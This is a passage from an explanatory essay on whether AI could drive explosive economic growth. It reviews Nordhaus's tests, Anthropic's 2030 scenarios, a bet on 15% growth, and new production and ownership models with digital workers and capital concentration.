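For the spending test, Nordhaus used data on up to 90 kinds of consumer goods and services going back to 1929. The Baumol effect, in which a shift in spending away from the fastest-improving goods slows consumption growth, has so far been small, at about 0.1 percentage points a year.

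Statisticians might simply have missed the gains. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody knew how to measure. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy about three quarters of information technology. If statisticians underestimated how fast it was improving, the airlines and other firms that use it would seem to become more productive for no visible reason, and he found no general pattern of that kind. Consumers' purchases come to about 2.5% of GDP. Even if statisticians underestimated productivity growth there by 10 points a year, they would miss only 0.25 points of growth in the whole economy. (The 2017 version of the paper gives 0.025 points, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

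### How the tests could miss a late change

Even in the kind of economy Nordhaus simulated, some of the early signs are faint. Suppose capital starts with a third of income. Machines improve by 10% a year and their number grows by 5%, so the effective amount of machinery grows by about 15%. With σ at 1.25, capital's earnings relative to labour's grow only a fifth as fast, or 3% a year. Capital's share of income then rises from 33.3% to 34.0% in the first year, which isn't much faster than the rise Nordhaus found in real data. The change would be noticeable sooner in output, which would already be growing by about 5% a year.

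If tasks are complements, Nordhaus's tests can show no sign of such growth until very late. In Korinek and Suh's example of rapid automation, capital received only 9% of income when machines could do 80% of tasks, but 91% when they could do 91%. An economist who applied the tests at the 80% mark would have seen workers earning nearly all income and wages close to their peak.

Nordhaus uses airline pilots to show why the last step matters so much. Cutting the number of pilots per plane from two to one doubles each pilot's productivity, while cutting it from one to none makes labour productivity infinite.

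In an online discussion of the published paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objected that Nordhaus relied on fairly little data from a short period and on strong assumptions about how technology changes, but still thought that recent stagnation was informative. Periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to persist, so decades of slow productivity growth are a reason to expect any explosion at least 20 to 40 years later than a simple extrapolation of long-run history would suggest. That is reasonable if the economy keeps working as it has, but it is a much weaker guide to the effects of a machine that can do any job, because the data come from economies without one.

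### The same signs in 2026

Nordhaus's data end in about 2015, before the current generation of AI, but the main series still don't show an explosion. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (September 2026) described growth of about 15% as more than seven times the current pace, which puts current growth at about 2%. Jones and Tonetti's figures, which end in late 2024, also show computers' share of business income still below its dot-com peak.

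Capital's share of income is harder to judge. If it had kept rising at the pace Nordhaus found, it would have gained about four points between 2015 and 2024. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* puts it at 40% in 2024 but describes the matching 60% for labour as a conventional value. The 40% figure therefore can't confirm a change of a few points, though it does show that capital's share is far below 80%.

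We shouldn't expect to see AI's effect in these figures yet. In late 2025, the US Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by size. But the same economists estimate that by mid-2026 AI was relevant to about 14% of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or about 1.4% of all work. If AI made that work about 40% more productive, it would have raised TFP by roughly 0.3% in total since 2024, which is too little to stand out from the usual ups and downs.

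The evidence on jobs has the same problem. According to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI's effects on the labour market as a whole have been "relatively muted" even though its use has grown rapidly. Studies of starting pay in the occupations most exposed to AI give mixed results. Starting pay is a useful measure because employers rarely cut existing employees' wages, while the pay of new hires moves almost one for one with productivity.

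These results fit a future in which AI's effects stay small, but also one in which a large change is just beginning. A calm labour market is good evidence that AI hasn't yet displaced many workers, but we can't infer much from it about what more capable AI would do. The estimate of how much work AI affects also has weaknesses, since it is based on how people used one company's model, Claude, in late 2025, and gives AI's help with a task half the weight of AI doing the task.

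### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes what the larger change might look like. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, and Jones is the Stanford economist who studies weak links with Tonetti. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people see AI's future, which is a good reason to look at how the model gets its results.

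The model is a task model with σ at 0.5. It divides workers into two groups. About 62% have cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and AI affects only their tasks. The rest, such as builders and electricians, do work that AI doesn't touch. The gain in productivity comes from a version of Hulten's formula:

gain in TFP ≈ labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × share of that work for which people use it × gain on each task.

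In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The gain of 0.45 is in logarithms and means that the work becomes 57% more productive. Because capability and adoption are multiplied, AI that can do twice as much has no extra effect if people use it half as often. Korinek told NPR that AI won't have an economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

The model also tracks workers who lose their jobs. Wages in cognitive occupations fall slowly, so firms lay people off, and those people have to look for other work. Changing occupation is hard, and in normal times only about one in seven unemployed Americans who find a job move between the two groups of occupations. The substantial and extreme scenarios assume that moving becomes harder still when many people try at once.

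| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of this that AI does on its own | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
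| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7% it reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labour share falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and creates no new tasks for people. GDP is a third larger than it would have been without AI, but workers' total earnings are almost exactly the same, because their share of income has fallen by a quarter. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Among workers, electricians and nurses' aides gain a lot, while office workers end up worse off.

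The model can't produce a singularity. Research speeds up only because a richer country spends more on it. If AI raises GDP by 5%, the research budget also rises by 5%, and technology that would have improved by 1% a year improves by at most 1.05%. Better technology never speeds up automation. Even without a singularity, labour's share of income in the model drops sharply within a few years, and pay stops following productivity.

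The extreme scenario gets most of its extra output from new capital. TFP ends up 13% higher than it would have been without AI, and the capital stock 56% larger. Capital in the model is normally worth about three and a half years of output, so the country would have to build extra capital worth nearly two years of output, most of it after 2027. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors acknowledge that they let capital grow more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that much of the new capital is computing power, which companies can build in a year or two with money from all over the world.

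Wages in the model depend heavily on how strongly capital responds. In the extreme scenario, leaving unemployment aside, the average wage does not rise if capital responds two thirds as strongly as assumed. If it responds a third as strongly, the average wage falls by about 14%, because workers have to compete with AI for scarce equipment.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports other complaints from outside economists who read a draft. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought that the modest scenario understates what the data already show, or that the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

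Korinek, Jones and their co-authors don't say how likely each scenario is, but they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. The median answers imply roughly the substantial scenario, and about one respondent in ten held views in line with the extreme one. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

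### Twice as rich or ten times as rich?

Benjamin Moll, one of those outside readers, and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind published their own view the same month, in a personal capacity. They suggest that anyone tempted to predict a growth rate should first ask how much richer people will be in 15 years.

| Growth a year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
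| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Doubling a country's income in 15 years, which most people would consider a great success, takes growth of only 4.7% a year. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% for the next ten. Matt Clancy, an economist who doubts that growth will explode, notes in a passage quoted by AEI that ten years of 20% growth would compress about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade. In the last such 90-year stretch, people went "from covered wagons to rocket ships".

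This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it can't show that they are wrong. Our sense of how rich a country could become in 15 years comes from a world in which people did most of the work. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing technology, while the richest economies would have to invent and build theirs.

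Moll and Imas accept that such growth is possible in theory, and their own example is a modified version of the Solow model, the standard textbook model of growth through saving. Zeira's formula, Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α), can also produce it. Suppose the existing machines could do ten times as much work as all the workers, people invest a quarter of output, a twentieth of the machines wear out each year, and technology, Z, never improves. If the share of work done by machines, α, rises from a third to two thirds within ten years, output grows by about 10% a year. If the same change takes 40 years, output grows by a little over 3% a year. Standard formulas can therefore produce double-digit growth, but in this example only if automation happens very quickly.

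### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas argue against expecting double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years because it would require five assumptions to hold together: fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on automated goods, enough customers for firms to keep investing, little damage from AI-driven cyberattacks, and explosive progress from automated research. Slow adoption and weak links are reasons to doubt the first. Spending matters because fast growth in automated goods adds little to GDP if people spend little on them. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 20% a year and everything else by 2%. GDP grows by 11% if people spend half their money on automated goods, but by only 5.6% if they spend a fifth.

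In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income barely changes, so the owners of capital would have to buy almost all the extra output, either for their own consumption or as new machines. If they expected too few customers for what those machines would make, they might stop investing. The model leaves out such shortages of demand, as well as financial crises and catastrophes.

But Moll and Imas go too far in saying that all five assumptions have to hold. In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% in a year even though technology is only 0.6% better than it would have been without AI. In the Zeira example, growth reached 10% with no improvement in technology. Explosive research may be necessary to keep growth that high for decades, but a burst of automation and investment could produce it for several years.

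Moll and Imas are sceptical about explosive growth. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for annual growth, though they say they aren't making a forecast. That rate would be more than twice the historical average and close to the 5.4% in Anthropic's substantial scenario.

Moll has also bet against such growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US income per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. They have staked $60,000 in total, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population includes only people, even if statisticians later count AI systems.

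At those odds, each side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll stands to lose $40,000 or gain $10,000, so the bet makes sense for him if he thinks the chance is below 20%, but it doesn't show that he thinks the chance is tiny. He would also win the bet if growth reached 12%, even though that would prove him and Imas wrong about double digits. Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill would win in 2030.

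### Why technologists and economists disagree

Moll and Imas are arguing mainly with people who build AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas advises people to allow for the economy doubling repeatedly in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year.

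Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected such predictions alongside economists' forecasts. In 2023, for example, Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8. In Cunningham's chart, economists almost always put the effect below three points a year, while AI insiders put it much higher, sometimes at 30. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts as low as 0.1 points.

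Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* and found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. Economists expect AI to be far more capable by 2030 but expect GDP and productivity to stay close to their historical trends, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid progress in AI, which they thought could greatly raise growth and inequality and lead many people to leave the labour force.

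The technologists' best argument comes from growth theory. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI workers, unlike human ones, can be produced, so a growing economy can make more of them and grow faster still. Besiroglu also said in the *Asterisk* debate that an acceleration on this scale would have precedents, because farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and industrial societies much faster again.

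Many technologists also extrapolate from trends in AI. *Thoughts by a non economist on AI and economics* assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete will keep doubling every six months. At that pace, if AI can complete an hour-long task today, then five years from now it could complete one that takes about half a working year. Someone who watches such a trend every day would naturally expect rapid economic growth as well.

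The economists' best argument is that economic growth has not followed such trends in the past. Computing power has improved enormously for decades, yet growth has stayed near 2%. Coey attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists regard as a serious limit on growth.

Models that include weak links can still produce very fast growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulated economy can grow by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% a year requires automating 50–70% of them. The simulation assumes a σ of about 0.6, while Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. Nobody has measured σ for advanced AI, and a modest difference in the assumed value can determine whether an economist expects very fast growth.

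Discussion hasn't brought forecasters and AI experts much closer on how likely such growth is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 people with outstanding forecasting records and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. At first, the forecasters' median answer was 5% and the experts' was 25%. The organisers rewarded people for explaining their reasoning and for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the forecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' was still 25%. In a later study, 22 people from both sides each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to its satisfaction, and their forecasts didn't converge either.

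Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), in which Clancy describes these experiments, concludes that both sides have weak arguments. A model that predicts explosive growth under some assumptions but not others gives nobody much reason to change their mind, so people keep their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has little to do with AI. Suppose both groups saw evidence that was twice as likely in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that wasn't. Someone who had put the chance of explosive growth at 5% should move to about 10%, and someone who had put it at 25% should move to 40%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from 20 percentage points to about 30.

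Moll and Imas are less even-handed, suggesting that AI insiders generalise from their own surroundings, believe what suits them or are too easily persuaded by elegant mathematics. Economists could also be generalising from their surroundings, since they spend their careers studying an economy that has grown by 2% a year.

Stronger evidence may arrive soon. Anthropic's three scenarios are almost identical in 2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. If AI were doing a third of all work in 2030, economic growth of 2% would be strong evidence against technologists' expectations, and growth of 15% would be equally strong evidence against economists'.

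## How must models of production and ownership change?

Most of the models behind these forecasts divide the inputs to production into capital and labour. An AI agent that can do an employee's job doesn't fit well into either category, because it does the work of labour but, like capital, can be increased by investment. Some of the changes economists have proposed to the models concern how an economy produces its output. Others concern who receives the income and how much of it they save, which matters more when most income comes from capital.

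### Workers that people can build

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the output of a task is what machines do plus what people do. Investment adds machines, but it can't add people. Coey suggests a third term for digital workers:

output of a task = B × K + A × L + C × D,

where D is the number of digital workers and C is the productivity of each. D also has its own law of growth:

yearly change in D = investment in AI − d × D,

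where d is the share of digital workers that go out of date each year. If d is 30%, a firm with 1,000 digital workers has to add 300 a year to stand still and 1,300 to double the number. No amount of money could make a human workforce grow like that. Coey's hope is that digital workers would remove the main drag on growth, which is that human labour grows so slowly.

Written this way, though, digital workers are hard to tell apart from machines, which also add directly to a task's output and multiply through investment. The new term therefore changes the forecast only if digital workers can do tasks that other machines can't, or if they multiply or improve faster.

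Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, put AI on labour's side of the formula instead. Leaving out a term for AI that makes people more productive, their formula is

Y = K^α × M^(1 − α), where M = [(1 − β) × L^ρ + β × D^ρ]^(1/ρ).

M is the combined work of people and digital workers, and β is the share of tasks that digital workers do. K is now only ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles. As before, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, but here σ measures how easily digital workers can replace people.

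### Ten years of doubling

Suppose an economy has 100 people and 100 digital workers, and the digital workers can do only a tenth of the tasks. Ordinary capital receives a third of income. If total output is 100, the people together earn 60 and the owners of the digital workers earn 7. The number of digital workers then doubles every year for ten years, to 102,400, while the number of people and amount of ordinary capital stay the same.

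| | Output | People earn | Owners of digital workers earn | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 7 | 60% |
| Year 10, σ = 0.5 | 107 | 72 | 0.01 | 67% |
| Year 10, σ = 2 | 656 | 96 | 341 | 15% |
| Year 10, σ = 5 | 1,535 | 35 | 988 | 2% |

With σ at 0.5, a thousandfold increase in digital workers adds only 7% to output. Each digital worker then earns about a millionth of what it did at the start, so people would stop building them long before year 10. The doubling can continue only if σ is above 1 or if digital workers learn to do more of the tasks.

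When σ is above 1, output grows enormously, but people's pay can rise or fall. Edhan and Hellman prove that adding digital workers raises people's total income only if σ is below 1/α, which is 3 in this example. Digital workers raise output, but they also use ordinary capital that people would otherwise work with. If investors added enough ordinary capital for it to grow as fast as output, people would earn 136 in year 10 even with σ at 5.

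Edhan and Hellman consider only values of σ above 1, where digital workers and people are substitutes. Below 1, the share of tasks that digital workers can do, β, matters far more than their number. If β had risen from 10% to 90% by year 10, output with σ at 0.5 would be 461 instead of 107. In the data-driven model of Farboodi and colleagues, where this share grows by itself, capital can end up doing almost everything even if capital and labour are complements at any given level of automation.

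The formula becomes misleading at full automation. When β reaches 100%, it puts people's income at zero, because people in it cannot work on tasks that digital workers also do. Coey's sum allows people to compete with digital workers. If each person could do the job of one digital worker, the 100 people would together earn about 6.6 in year 10, a ninth of their starting pay.

### Hardware and software

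A more radical proposal is to stop dividing inputs into capital and labour at all. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, start from the observation that producing anything takes physical action and instructions for that action. They call whatever performs the action hardware, and whatever supplies the instructions software:

Y = F(X, S).

Hardware (X) combines machines with people's physical labour, and software (S) combines computer programs with people's thinking. Machines can replace physical labour and programs can replace thinking, but production needs both hardware and software, so these are the essential complements. Capital and labour only looked like the complements because machines supplied most of the hardware while people supplied nearly all the software.

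If machines did all the physical work and people did all the thinking, X would be capital, S would be labour, and the formula would be the standard one. This helps explain why economists have usually found a σ of no more than 1 between capital and labour. They were mostly measuring how poorly machines work without instructions. We can learn little from these estimates about whether a program can replace a person who gives instructions.

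Growiec and colleagues use the framework to question a common lesson from history. When machines took over physical labour during the Industrial Revolution, people moved into jobs that required thinking. We can't infer from this where people would go if software took over the thinking too. Workers who lose cognitive jobs to AI could move back into physical work, as they do in Kording and Marinescu's model, but only until robots can do that work as well.

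The framework also changes the growth forecast. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so once it no longer needs human thinking, its quantity can grow as fast as the computers that run it. People can build both computers and robots, and output then grows with them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same framework. In its model, if some human thinking remains essential, it limits output, while full automation makes long-run growth proportional to the growth of computing power and robots. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec expects growth to speed up roughly tenfold and labour's share of income to fall towards zero.

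The result for labour's share is stronger than the growth forecast, which needs more assumptions. Labour's share can vanish even though hardware and software remain complements, because doing essential work protects people only if nothing else can do it. But if computing power grows by 50% a year and robots by 10%, output can't grow by 50% for long, because software needs machines to carry out its instructions. Growiec and colleagues also assume that energy and raw materials are plentiful enough not to limit production.

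A test of the framework on US data from 1968 to 2019 found that machines did a growing share of the physical work and programs a growing share of the information processing. Software as a whole grew faster than hardware. But human capital, meaning people's education and skills, contributed most to growth, followed by digital software. The data therefore support the new categories better than the forecast, which concerns a time when human skill no longer matters.

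### Is AI capital or labour?

Economists also use rules of thumb that conflict when AI is both capital and labour. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks what would happen to the price of chips, electricity and robots if together they could do anything an ambitious adult can do, including starting companies.

Two established economic principles imply opposite predictions about the price of artificial workers. A growing population doesn't make work run out, because people find new productive things to do, so the price should stay high however many artificial workers there are. But when demand for a manufactured product rises, firms build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply, so the price should fall and stay low.

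Byrnes argues that both forces would operate at once. Firms would make more artificial workers when their price is high, and entrepreneurs would find new uses for them when it is low. Supply and demand would keep driving each other up, and the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. This contradicts a third rule, that such growth is absurd, so Byrnes concludes that economists can't keep all three rules.

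Suppose a robot and the chips that run it cost $100,000. If it works 8,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, it earns $240,000, enough to pay for two more robots. The number of robots could then more than double every year. If the added robots pushed the value of an hour's work down to $3, each would earn only $24,000 a year and take about four years to pay for itself. Whether the number of robots more than doubles each year depends on how quickly new uses for robots appear compared with new robots, and Byrnes's rules can't determine that.

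A reader also pointed out in the essay's comments that "high" and "low" depend on the comparison. An artificial worker might stay valuable relative to what it costs to make while becoming a tiny part of the economy. The AK model in growth theory already allows for this, since a machine's earnings in that model don't fall as machines multiply. The equations can accommodate a machine that behaves like both capital and labour, though Byrnes is right that the usual intuitions about the two fail.

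### Research that aims at the bottleneck

Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task. Coey would let inventors concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the potential profit is largest. One way to write this is to give each task i its own technology and its own researchers:

yearly improvement in Z_i = c × R_i^λ × Z_i^φ,

where R_i is the research effort aimed at task i.

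Directing research at a bottleneck helps more if the bottleneck has been neglected than if many people have already tried to remove it. Suppose an economy needs two tasks in fixed proportions, and technology improves one by 9% a year and the other by 1%. Output soon grows by only 1% a year. If the slow task lags because nine tenths of researchers work on the fast one, splitting them evenly would raise growth to 5%. But if researchers are already split evenly and the slow task is nine times as hard to improve, putting nine tenths of them on it would raise growth to only 1.8%.

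Coey also suggests separating ideas about AI from other ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more research. AI could skip the first step. If

digital workers = computing power × software efficiency,

then the model includes the software loop, and AI can start to improve itself before GDP has changed.

Some models already make the separation. In *GATE* (2025), a planner divides output between consumption, computers, hardware research, software research and all other capital. General technology stays constant, so faster growth must come from automation and investment. Davidson and colleagues also separate several kinds of research, but they set σ at 1, which leaves out weak links. Jones and Tonetti include weak links but model only one stock of ideas. Neither model alone can show whether the software loop would overcome the weak links.

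AI might also change research in ways that require only new parameter values, not a new equation. Coey notes that AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and choose better experiments, which would raise λ. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and φ from 0 to 0.3, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) rises from 0.5 to 1.07, just above the level at which improvement in AI software accelerates by itself.

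### People and machines on the same task

The usual task model assigns each task to either a person or a machine, but many people who use AI work with it. A model can allow for this by giving each task its own version of the production function:

output of a task = [(B × K)^ρ + (A × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

with σ below 1, so that the task needs both. Better machines then also raise the output of the people doing the task. Coey suggests that this could make fast growth easier to reach, because the weak links would benefit from AI before AI could take them over.

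AI could also leave production permanently limited by the tasks it doesn't speed up. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours writing software and two hours checking it. If AI does the writing instantly, the programmer can finish five times as much in the same time. After that, faster AI adds nothing until the checking speeds up too. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking will become the main limit on growth, because the cost of doing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

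Joint work therefore gives a large gain early on but may slow growth later. Whether it keeps slowing growth depends on whether AI can also do the checking, which is the familiar question of whether machines can do every task. Economists could get much the same result from the old model by treating writing and checking as separate tasks.

Edhan and Hellman apply a similar idea to whole jobs. A job keeps its human worker as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person. If each job has ten core tasks and machines take over tasks at random, 65% of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90% of tasks, but fewer than 10% do when machines can do 99%. Job counts could therefore look reassuring until automation was nearly complete.

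Near that point, labour income and the number of human jobs can shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs needn't fall. But if as many people as before want work, average earnings across all of them, with or without jobs, still fall towards zero. Statistics that cover only people with jobs would not show this fall.

### Who pays for the machines?

Many growth models give the whole country a single saving rate, so it makes no difference to growth who receives the income. Edhan and Hellman return to an older approach, which Kaldor used in 1955, and let people save different fractions of different kinds of income:

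total saving = Σ (saving rate × income from each source).

Automation can undermine its own funding, because workers' savings help pay for new machines that reduce workers' income. Edhan and Hellman define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of capital and digital workers save enough to maintain and extend automation without money from human workers.

In the worked example, suppose owners save 30% of their income, workers save 10%, and automation costs 15 a year. At the start, owners save 12 and workers save 6, so owners need some of the workers' savings to pay for automation. By year 10, with σ at 2, owners save 168 and can pay for automation on their own unless its cost has risen more than elevenfold.

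Breakaway can continue even when a step of automation lowers output. Suppose the next step cuts output from 100 to 98 but raises owners' income from 40 to 50. Their savings rise from 12 to 15, which can pay for more automation even though the country has become poorer. In the standard model, competitive firms wouldn't take such a step, because they automate a task only when that saves money. Edhan and Hellman leave open why anyone would take it, and show only that a lack of funds wouldn't prevent it.

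Ownership also affects how much households save. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) distinguishes the return on investment from the return households receive, which depends on whether they own the income from automation. In its optimistic case, AI raises productivity enough for households to save more, and both capital and consumption grow. If foreigners or a few firms owned the income from automation, the same technology could leave most households with less to save.

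### When wealth stops correcting itself

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this has not been true so far but probably will be. Diminishing returns to capital have stopped the rich from getting ever further ahead just by saving, but that limit disappears once machines no longer need people.

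What remains is a simple rule:

growth of a family's wealth = saving rate × return.

Suppose two families start equally rich and live entirely on their investments. One saves 90% of its income and the other saves 50%. At a return of 5% a year, the thriftier family is 2.6 times as rich after 50 years. At 20%, it is 33 times as rich. Today the poorer family's children could catch up by earning good wages, but full automation would remove that option.

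Much would depend on who owned what at the start. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares and the poorest half own 1%. If all income came from capital, and people owned capital in the same proportions as those shares, the poorest half would receive 1% of national income. Even if national income were ten times what it is today, they would receive on average only a fifth of today's average income.

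Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but owning a home wouldn't help them much because an ordinary house is of little use to an economy of robots. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which has room for solar panels. Small investors also can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies, because those companies are private. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

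The same reasoning applies between countries and generations. Poor countries have grown quickly by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, and that advantage would end if labour no longer mattered. Young people now build wealth by saving from their wages, but in an automated economy they would depend on what their parents gave them. Trammell and Patel expect inheritance and charitable trusts to become much more important.

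### How far does capital's share rise?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would reach 100%. If robots are imperfect substitutes for people, it reaches 100% only if capital grows without limit. Investors add capital only while it earns enough to replace worn-out machines and reward them for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI equipment could lose 30% of its value a year, because newer models make it obsolete, and that savers want another 3%. Capital would then have to earn 33% a year, however much of it there was.

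Korinek and Suh's simulated economy would meet that condition, because each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. If each unit produced only a quarter, the economy would fail the condition, and capital's share of income might stop at 60% or 80%, leaving workers with a real stake in growth. Scarce land could have the same effect on investment, though landowners would then take some of the income.

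The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because machines become obsolete when better or cheaper ones appear. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns $40 a year. Over the year it loses $5 of its value to wear and $25 because new machines become a quarter cheaper, so its owner makes 10%. A new one then costs $75. If it also earns $40 a year and loses value at the same rate, the return is 23%. Obsolescence hurts people who already own machines, but falling prices make it easier to justify buying the next one, as long as its output remains valuable.

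Machines that could replace people perfectly would make labour worthless only if machine time became almost free. Albrecht also says that perfect replacement would be enough, but in the earlier model, where people and robots are interchangeable, the wage never fell.

The two sides also disagree about taxes. Trammell and Patel favour a steep, worldwide tax on large fortunes. They admit that it would harm the economy more than it does today, because in an AK economy less saving means permanently slower growth. In the earlier example of an AK economy with unchanging machines, cutting the saving rate from 40% to 20% would reduce growth from 15% to 5%. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. It would make spending more equal, but wealth would still become concentrated.

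Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. If savers insist on 4% after tax, capital taxed at 50% has to earn 8% before tax. People build fewer machines until the return rises to 8%, and the remaining workers produce and earn less. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because savers can always spend their money instead of investing it.

This is a serious objection while production still requires both machines and people, which is the period Albrecht has in mind. It no longer holds if the two become interchangeable, because wages then stop depending on how many machines there are. The best tax may therefore change during the transition, and a government could do harm by adopting the later tax too early. Both sides assume that people still own the capital and that governments can tax it.

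### New numbers or new models?

Some of these changes, such as a higher σ, λ or φ, only put different numbers into existing formulas. Joint work within a task is close to this kind of change. Other changes alter the structure of the model. The standard production function doesn't let people build more labour, whatever numbers are put into it, and a model with one average household can't show what happens when a few families own everything.

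Changing a parameter can matter as much as changing a model's structure. In the worked example, adding digital workers to the formula was a structural change, but whether they raised output by 7% or by more than sixfold depended on σ, an ordinary parameter.

Restrepo shows that a standard task model can also arrive at a new structure without any new assumption about how tasks combine. Once computers can do all the work that growth requires and computing power is plentiful, output becomes

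Y = p × (Q + H) + N,

where Q is the world's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace the people who do the same work as AI. N is the output of people in work that AI has left to them, and p is what one unit of computing power produces. Before, a formula such as K^α × L^(1−α) gave zero output without people. Now their absence would cost only what they themselves add. Restrepo derives this from almost any initial production function in which doubling all inputs doubles output.

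That result helps the defenders of ordinary theory, who say that "it takes a model to beat a model". Coey quotes the saying and concedes that it is far easier to suggest extensions than to build them. Whether joint work raises growth depends partly on who does the checking, and whether obsolescence discourages investment depends partly on the price of the next machine. Without equations, it is hard to tell which effects are larger. It would also have been hard to guess that workers' income in Edhan and Hellman's model depends on whether σ is above 1/α.

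But a model with correct mathematics can still rest on a bad assumption that is hard to see. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that economists who write about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated, and sometimes don't notice them. An economist who treats labour as something nobody can build has assumed away much of what people disagree about, however carefully they estimate everything else.

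Any new model must also explain the past, and some can. Coey's formula is the same as the old one when there are no digital workers. Growiec's framework reduces to the standard model and reproduces the Kaldor facts when machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking. Economists therefore can't use the past century of data to choose between the old models and the new ones. They would need to know how easily digital workers can replace people, which they can start to measure only as firms employ large numbers of both.

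## Which assumptions about people, property and markets stop being safe?

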